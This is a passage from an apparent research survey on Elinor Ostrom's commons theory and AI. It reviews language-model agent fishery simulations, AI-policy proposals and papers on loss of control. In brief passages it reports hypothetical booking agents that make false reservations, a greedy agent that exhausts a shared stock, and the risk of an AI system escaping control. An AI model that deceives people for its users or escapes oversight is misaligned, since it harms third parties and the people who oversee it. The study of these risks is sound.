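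Groups with elected leaders harvested 55% more in total than groups without leaders, and lasted 129% longer. The detailed results are less favorable to elections. The table covers groups of eight GPT-4o agents that the researchers had told to be truthful.

| Leadership | Total harvest | Cycles survived, out of 6 | Groups surviving to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 1.9 | 0% |
| Elected | 179 | 4.5 | 63% |
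| Fixed, told to value the group's reward | 221 | 5.8 | 90% |
| Fixed, told to outdo the others | 101 | 1.1 | 0% |

A permanent leader with good intentions did better than an elected one, while a permanent leader with bad intentions did terribly. Voting protected groups from bad leaders, since competitive candidates often received no votes. These candidates were easy to identify, however, because the researchers had written each candidate's character into its instructions and the candidates' plans reflected it. Leaders also saw a report of each agent's catch. When Faulkner and colleagues compare groups that elected leaders with leaderless ones, they therefore cannot separate the effect of voting from the effects of generous characters, written plans and better monitoring.

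#### Agents that write binding laws

Nobody had to obey the winner of the elections, but *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) lets agents bind one another. Five agents share the lake for 12 rounds, and each needs 7 units of fish per round to survive. They propose laws as short computer programs, which can limit catches, impose penalties, move savings or expel a member. If a majority votes for a law, the simulation applies it automatically in every later round.

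Rehm tested eight models from four developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3, with five runs per model in each condition. Agents in the comparison groups could talk but could not make laws. The table shows how often a group reached the last round without anyone starving.

| Lake | Sustainable catch per round | Catch five agents need | Talk only | Talk and laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
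| Abundant | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Shrinks, with just enough over the whole game | 32.5 by the end | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Shrinks until it cannot feed everyone | 28 by the end | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

Even the gain under abundance is uncertain. It was statistically significant on its own (*p* = 0.035) but not after correction for six comparisons (*p* = 0.21). Results also differed greatly between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 groups went from no successes in five runs to four, while Mistral Small 4 groups fell from three to one.

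When the lake could not feed everyone, the agents proposed remedies but rarely passed them. Across all three lakes, 17% of proposals were laws that would immediately expel a named member, and only 1.6% of those laws passed. Extended reasoning raised survival on the harshest lake from 2.5% to 27.5%, and every success involved reducing the membership. Letting one agent enact laws without a vote raised survival there only to 15%, a difference that could be due to chance. Hardin's Leviathan therefore did not help much here, although the dictators also passed fewer laws than the voters did.

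Giving groups a treasury of 100 units worked as well as extended reasoning. Once the lake had shrunk, a group was 7 units short each round, or at most 84 over the whole game, so the treasury could cover the shortfall if the agents voted to share it. Still, only 11 of the 40 groups with a treasury succeeded, and ten of those kept all five members. The commons users Ostrom studied also faced droughts and bad harvests. At Yamanoka, they got through a depression because inspectors quietly ignored theft, which isn't possible under an automatic law.

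The paper presents this lawmaking as a working version of Ostrom's principle of collective choice, but it cites the 2010 review by Cox and colleagues rather than Ostrom herself. Her ideas had become familiar enough in this field that researchers could use them without citing her.

### Which design principles the simulations have tested

| Principle | Closest test | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
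| Clear boundaries | Perolat and colleagues let agents defend territories | Agents held land by force and never agreed who belonged |
| Rules that fit the place | Rehm let agents write their own catch limits | A comparison with rules copied from another lake |
| Collective choice | Gupta and colleagues and Rehm let agents vote on rules | Clear evidence of a benefit when resources are scarce |
| Monitoring | Gupta and colleagues let agents check on one another | Offenders who can hide what they took |
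| Graduated sanctions | None | A comparison of rising penalties with fixed ones |
| Conflict resolution | Faulkner and colleagues included group discussion | A body that settles disputes over what a rule means |
| Right to organise | Rehm compared groups with and without lawmaking | An outside authority that might overrule the group |
| Nested enterprises | None | Small groups inside larger ones |

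Collective choice is the best-tested of Ostrom's principles, and it is easy to add to a program as a vote. Testing the neglected principles requires longer histories or more layers of organisation. Graduated sanctions would be fairly simple to test, and they matter for AI because nobody knows whether small first penalties would encourage developers to comply or to take risks.

### From simulated fishers to AI companies

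A language model's behaviour at a simulated lake is weak evidence about people who run AI companies. Models are trained on a great deal of text about fisheries and game theory, and Gupta and colleagues warned that when a simulation states its rewards explicitly, a model may retrieve a familiar answer from its training instead of working one out. Small changes in wording can also reverse the results. When the lake could not feed everyone, Rehm's agents accepted their own removal 91% of the time after a sentence about duty to the community, and 2.5% of the time after one about self-interest. Executives respond to framing too, but they also have investors, employees and laws to consider.

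The basic GovSim also gives all its agents the same role and the same rights to the resource, but leading AI developers differ in money, chips and political support. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* introduces a variant in which one agent may seize everything left in the pool, which better matches a race that one competitor might win outright.

These experiments are more directly useful for governing AI systems themselves, since companies increasingly have many agents work together. Rehm asked whether safety could come from the institutions that agents build, as well as from training each one. The paper cites *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report, for the point that many risks arise between agents. Its 44 authors include Leibo and Hadfield, who had read Ostrom, and The Anh Han, whose race models of 2019 and 2021 had left her out.

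*Restitution Over Deterrence* describes the simulation most relevant to a race between AI developers. One greedy outsider joined a fishery whose other members were cooperating, and the stock fell to zero within two or three rounds. Social pressure did not stop the outsider. When the group could vote to return an offender's catch to the lake, results improved by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four families of models. The remedy works because the group can put the fish back. Developers could do something similar with money or computing time that a rival gained by cutting corners, but they could not take back an AI system that had already escaped control.

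## Ostrom in AI policy and institutional research, 2023 to 2026

While computer scientists were testing Ostrom's ideas on simulated fishers, other people were bringing her work into AI policy. Several had ties to Indiana University, where she and Vincent Ostrom founded the research centre now called the Ostrom Workshop. Most asked who should own AI and have a say in how it develops, and mentioned races to build dangerous systems only in passing.

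### From the Ostrom Workshop to AI policy

Divya Siddarth co-founded the Collective Intelligence Project, which looks for democratic ways to govern powerful technologies. Her Noema author page lists her as a visiting fellow at the Ostrom Workshop and a research director at the RadicalxChange Foundation, part of the movement that Glen Weyl founded. The Ash Center's *How AI Fails Us*, which she and Weyl wrote with others, urged funders to turn away from centralised, autonomous AI and towards technology that helps people cooperate, as Wikipedia does.

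In *The Case for Collective Intelligence @ iWORD 2022*, a talk at a conference on reimagining democracy, Siddarth observed that AI systems learn from books, forum posts and computer code that vast numbers of people wrote. She wanted those people to share the benefits and suggested forms of joint ownership that would build on research into commons, though she did not name Ostrom. For example, people could form coalitions that decide how developers may use members' data.

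She also replied to AI safety researchers who fear that nobody can specify the human values a superintelligent system should follow. She said societies already handle disagreements over values through laws, contracts, elections and markets, and have never needed a single formula. This is a good answer to whose values should count, but it does not help with a developer who skips safety tests to beat competitors. Her discussion of funding came closer to that problem. Venture capital pays for most AI and encourages companies to race, so she proposed matching funds that would give their providers a share in decisions. She acknowledged that participation can be slow. Her best example, a public process for designing an algorithm that matches kidneys to patients, took ten years.

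In June 2023 Siddarth and Geoff Mulgan, a professor at University College London, proposed a Global AI Observatory modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. It would record AI incidents, keep a register of the most important systems, and gather facts about spending and effects that companies often keep to themselves, a job similar to that of the engineers in West Basin. Siddarth and Mulgan thought shared incident reports could reduce the risk of arms races.

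The proposal does not mention Ostrom, and it includes the line "the age of self-governance is now over." Mulgan was criticising AI companies that wanted to regulate themselves without governments. Ostrom would not necessarily have disagreed, since the pumpers she studied had relied on courts and a state legislature. Mulgan also complained that "wild claims of existential risk" had distracted politicians and the media, so a reader worried about human extinction might not have looked to this group for help. Yet Lewis Hammond of the Cooperative AI Foundation had helped with the first version of the proposal, and he later led a large report on risks from interacting AI systems.

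Commons scholars took up AI at the June 2025 conference of the International Association for the Study of the Commons, which gives an Elinor Ostrom Award. Kouper, Jolley and colleagues (2025) presented *Collective Action and Public Participation in AI*, work by researchers from Indiana University and the US development agency USAID. They noted that AI can be a private good, a club good or a public good depending on how people use it. They studied how AI in poorer countries was described in documents from the United Nations, the World Economic Forum and the US government, and whether the public had any part in it. They worried that companies might restrict access to knowledge that should benefit everyone. They considered safety as one principle alongside equity, responsibility and fitting AI to local needs.

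### The appeal of polycentric governance

Policy writers with no evident tie to Indiana mostly borrowed one idea from Ostrom, polycentric governance. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) had already cited her 2010 article on the subject, two years after Dafoe's agenda left her out. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) draws on her studies of water and fisheries to argue that a network of governments, companies and civil society groups may suit AI better than a hierarchy with one point of control.

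Ostrom's evidence does not show that every patchwork of authorities will work. West Basin had hundreds of independent decision-makers while its pumpers were ruining it, and it recovered only after the pumpers had agreed on limits and had a court to enforce them. A world with many AI regulators may have neither, which would let companies choose the most lenient regulator.

Studies of open AI projects have made more use of the design principles themselves. The Reflexive Machine's *Governing the Ungovernable* describes a conference paper that applied the principles to Prime Intellect, EleutherAI and Hugging Face, three organisations that build or share AI openly.

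### Three versions of an AI commons

Three papers from 2025 and 2026 go further and build their arguments on Ostrom's research. They disagree about what the shared resource is.

#### Influence over AI

*In search of a global governance mechanism for Artificial Intelligence (AI)* appeared in a public policy journal in April 2025. According to a consultancy's summary, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, the article treats global AI governance as a common good that the United States, China and the European Union compete to shape. It classes influence over AI's development as hard to exclude others from, because any of the three can seek it, and as rivalrous, because if one dominates, the others cannot. It recommends several linked institutions instead of one world body, with monitoring that the powers agree on, graduated sanctions and international organisations that supply trustworthy information.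 It warns that without cooperation the powers may race to the bottom on safety and fail to manage existential risks.

Influence fits the definition of a common-pool resource, but a power that gives some up leaves more for its rivals, whereas fish breed, so all the boats catch more in the long run if each takes less now. The shared gain available to the three powers is protection from a catastrophe, which is a public good. West Basin's pumpers could tolerate a holdout, but if one of only three powers refuses to join, the agreement loses a third of its potential members and perhaps the one most likely to win the race.

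#### The performance of a company

In *From Firms to Computation* (2025), Michael Harré, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, examines companies that employ both people and AI agents. He calls Ostrom's design principles "alignment operators", meaning rules that change how agents interact so that they benefit from cooperating. The agents share the results of the whole organisation rather than a pasture or fishery, and each can benefit itself in ways that harm the organisation.

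Harré used the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, to separate two kinds of competition. If *w* is how much an agent or group spreads and π is the trait of interest, the change in the average trait is

*w̄*Δπ̄ = Cov(*w*, π) between groups + the average of Cov(*w*, π) within groups.

Cov, or covariance, is positive when agents or groups with more of the trait also spread more. Harré then added terms for AI agents and for the effects people and AI agents have on each other.

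A small example shows why the two parts can work against each other. A company has two teams of 100 AI agents and makes more copies of the agents that seem to perform well. In each team, a careless agent gets half a copy more, on average, than a careful one because it finishes faster. But careful agents help their whole team, so a team with many of them grows more. Careful agents get 2.1 copies each and careless ones 2.6 in team A, compared with 0.9 and 1.4 in team B.

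| | Careful agents at the start | Careful agents after copying |
|---|---|---|
| Team A | 80 of 100 (80%) | 168 of 220 (76%) |
| Team B | 20 of 100 (20%) | 18 of 130 (14%) |
| Whole company | 100 of 200 (50%) | 186 of 350 (53%) |

The share of careful agents falls in both teams but rises in the company, because team A grows faster. If a rule takes half a copy away from each careless agent, carelessness no longer brings an advantage within a team, and the careful share of the company rises to 62%. Harré wanted Ostrom's rules to have this effect. His worked example uses a prisoner's dilemma to show graduated sanctions, a principle that researchers had neglected in the simulations with language models.

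The same equation is less encouraging about a race between companies, because competition between groups favours care only if careful groups grow faster. If customers and investors reward whichever company launches first, competition will favour careless companies. Good rules inside a company could then make matters worse by helping its staff and agents race more effectively. Harré included AI safety in his theory, but treated it mainly as a question of keeping agents in line with their organisation's aims.

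#### Data, computing power and electricity

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, made the fullest use of Ostrom. He argued that most writers on AI governance see only the two options Hardin offered, private ownership and state regulation. Many projects already follow a third course. Members of data cooperatives jointly control the use of their data, and researchers in the BigScience collaboration built a language model on publicly funded supercomputers and released it openly.

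Garrido-Merchán sorted such projects by what they share and how they govern it. He listed five resources: data, computing power, models, knowledge (including tests of AI systems) and energy. Crossing these with Ostrom's eight principles gives a grid of 40 cells. A group of hospitals that trains a model together without pooling patients' records scores well on boundaries, monitoring and collective choice, but poorly on graduated sanctions. A public computing centre monitors its users well but gives them little say in the rules.

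Copying a file does not use it up, so Garrido-Merchán had to explain how data or a model could be a commons. He relied on Ostrom's later work with Charlotte Hess on knowledge. Somebody has to correct a dataset's errors, record where its material came from and defend its licence. If everyone uses the dataset and nobody does this work, its quality declines, so the problem is more like maintaining an irrigation canal than preventing overgrazing.

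Computing power fits less well, because chips are private goods in Ostrom's scheme. Garrido-Merchán called it a commons when a community makes decisions about it together. This use of the word is reasonable, but it refers to a form of ownership, while Ostrom's "common-pool resource" refers to a kind of resource. We therefore cannot infer from her evidence about fisheries that shared ownership of chips will work as well. He acknowledged that computing power is the hardest of the five to hold in common, and that an openly released model changes little if a few companies own the machines needed to run it.

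| Paper | Shared resource | Users | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| *In search of a global governance mechanism for Artificial Intelligence (AI)* | Influence over how AI develops | The United States, China and the European Union | Included among the dangers of failing to cooperate |
| Harré | An organisation's joint performance | Employees and AI agents | Safety treated mainly as alignment within organisations |
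| Garrido-Merchán | Data, computing power, models, knowledge and energy | Communities that produce these resources or depend on them | Absent from the main tensions he lists |

Those tensions are false claims of openness, scarce computing power, free riding and the conflict between growth and sustainability. The omission of catastrophic risk matters because openness can increase that risk. Nobody can take back a model that strangers have downloaded. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) identifies this conflict between sharing advances in safety and limiting the spread of capabilities with dangerous military or security uses. A commons of safety tests would avoid much of the problem, but a commons of the most powerful models might not.

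### Ostrom in writing about loss of control

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a widely discussed paper of January 2025, shows how far Ostrom's work still was from some of the writing on catastrophe. David Krueger, who co-wrote it, had also co-written ARCHES. The paper argues that humanity could lose control without any AI system seizing power. Companies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI replaces them in these roles, institutions have less reason to consider what people want. A country that holds back to protect its citizens may fall behind, so the remedy depends on international cooperation.

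The paper calls for help from institutional theory, political science and anthropology, fields Ostrom worked in or drew on. Yet its reference list includes neither her nor Hardin, though it does include a post by Scott Alexander about companies that run without people. Rationalist writing was still supplying some of the ideas about coordination, as it had for Bostrom and his colleagues five years earlier.

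Ostrom's cases would have strengthened the paper's diagnosis more than its remedies. Irrigators had a say in the rules partly because the canal needed their labour, and they caught cheats partly because they were in the fields anyway. If machines clear the canals and open the gates, farmers lose both advantages. Communities could pay for monitors instead, but they would then have to rely on the monitors' honesty, which Ostrom's farmers mostly did not have to do.

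*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) cites Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* several times, along with Hardin and the work on gradual disempowerment. Joel Leibo, one of the paper's five authors, helped build the 2017 apple orchard simulation, so multi-agent researchers themselves brought Ostrom's work into research on superintelligence.

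Trivedi and colleagues call an AI system solipsistic if its developers train and test it as though the world will not react to it. Their opening example imagines three restaurant-booking systems that learn to make false reservations to secure tables for their users. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and prices rise to match demand that does not exist. Fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables, although every system has done what its developers asked. A test using last month's bookings would have missed the problem, because the restaurants had not yet changed their behaviour. The researchers want developers to test systems against people and programs that adapt, and to design institutions along with the systems.

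Trivedi and colleagues use Ostrom for the claim that large groups keep cooperating when institutions make cooperation worthwhile for each member. She also found that people in her laboratory often kept unenforced promises even when it cost them money. Engineers would build most of the institutions described in the paper, such as reputation systems and bidding rules, whereas the people who used the commons Ostrom studied wrote their own rules. Trivedi and colleagues partly make up for this by insisting that people affected by an AI system must be able to challenge its decisions.

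Trivedi's group also responds to the argument for a single, well-aligned system, which it traces to Bostrom. Citing Ostrom and Hardin, the group concedes that spreading power among many parties guarantees nothing. But it argues that a single system would still have to operate among people, companies and other programs that respond to it, and that if the system's values were slightly wrong, nothing would be there to correct it. The second point is strong, but the first is weaker against the singleton Bostrom had in mind, which could prevent anyone from responding in a way that mattered.

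*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* and her dictionary entry on the tragedy of the commons. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), which is about how authority works when one party is vastly more capable than another, cites her 2010 article on polycentric systems. The Hammond-led report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that companies may soon put AI agents in charge of shared resources such as roads and communication networks.

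Ostrom's work now appears in writing about catastrophic risk, but mostly in discussions of how AI systems will treat one another and the people around them. It has influenced writing about data, computing power and open models in more detail, and has had much less influence on writing about the race between developers, which first prompted the comparison with Hardin's pasture.

That race has produced a good example for her theory. By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies on the safety of their most advanced systems. In February 2026 Anthropic removed a promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing collective-action problems as a reason, according to an updated version of *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). A company that pauses alone is like a fish farmer who runs the only filter on the lake. AI companies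 could avoid that position as the West Basin pumpers did, by promising to pause only once enough of their rivals had made the same promise. But if one company outside the agreement could win the race, the agreement would have to include every serious competitor.

### Whether AI companies are too unlike villagers

The Cosmos Institute, which trains and funds technologists, has published one of the more developed arguments for using Ostrom in AI policy, *When Decentralization Fails*. The piece proposes giving more power to existing bodies whose members understand a particular use of AI. Cancer doctors, for instance, learn how well a diagnostic system works by using it. A medical board could refuse to approve practices that rely on unsafe tools, insurers could charge those practices more, and hospitals could decline to buy the tools. The piece rejects handing AI to "communities" because nobody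 can say who belongs to them and activists might easily take them over.

According to the essay, this approach has limits. States must act, often together, to protect the most powerful models from theft and to decide which capabilities are too dangerous. Creating more professional bodies would not change the fact that a handful of companies build those models. On this view, Ostrom's methods are most useful after a company has released a system, when it may be too late to prevent a catastrophe.

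One reader raised a more basic objection in the comments on the Cosmos Institute's essay. Ostrom's commons worked, the reader wrote, because their members had "relational thickness, shared risk, and time horizons long enough to absorb conflict." A doctor who rejects a popular AI tool may lose referrals or face retaliation. If refusing is too risky, a medical board will approve whatever the companies sell. Another reader pointed out that fishers want the fish to survive so they can keep fishing, whereas taxi drivers asked to judge a driverless car have a reason to call it unsafe even if it is safe.

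The essay partly answers both. It relies on several bodies with different interests, so a captured medical board need not decide the outcome. An insurer that has to pay for mistakes also shares the risk without needing personal ties to anyone, and it gains nothing by calling a safe tool dangerous. This could work well for faulty diagnoses but would do little about a global catastrophe, because the insurer might not survive to pay.

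Trivedi and colleagues accept much of the objection. They write that cooperation arises naturally only when the same parties meet repeatedly, can identify one another, and can punish cheats before the damage builds up. AI systems often deal with strangers through intermediaries, and their owners can retrain them or hide behind shell companies. Trivedi and colleagues propose creating the missing conditions with reputation systems and shared standards of acceptable conduct.

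Ostrom's evidence suggests that people can cooperate without knowing each other well. Strangers cooperated in her laboratory experiments, and farmers who distrusted one another cooperated at Gal Oya. The West Basin pumpers relied more on published records than on friendship. Long acquaintance helped in places like Törbel, but it does not guarantee cooperation. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and the two companies still became rivals.

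Shared risk is harder to replace. In each of those field cases, anyone who cheated would still need the water the next year. A catastrophe would hurt every AI developer too, but only one of them can be first, and they disagree about how likely a catastrophe is.
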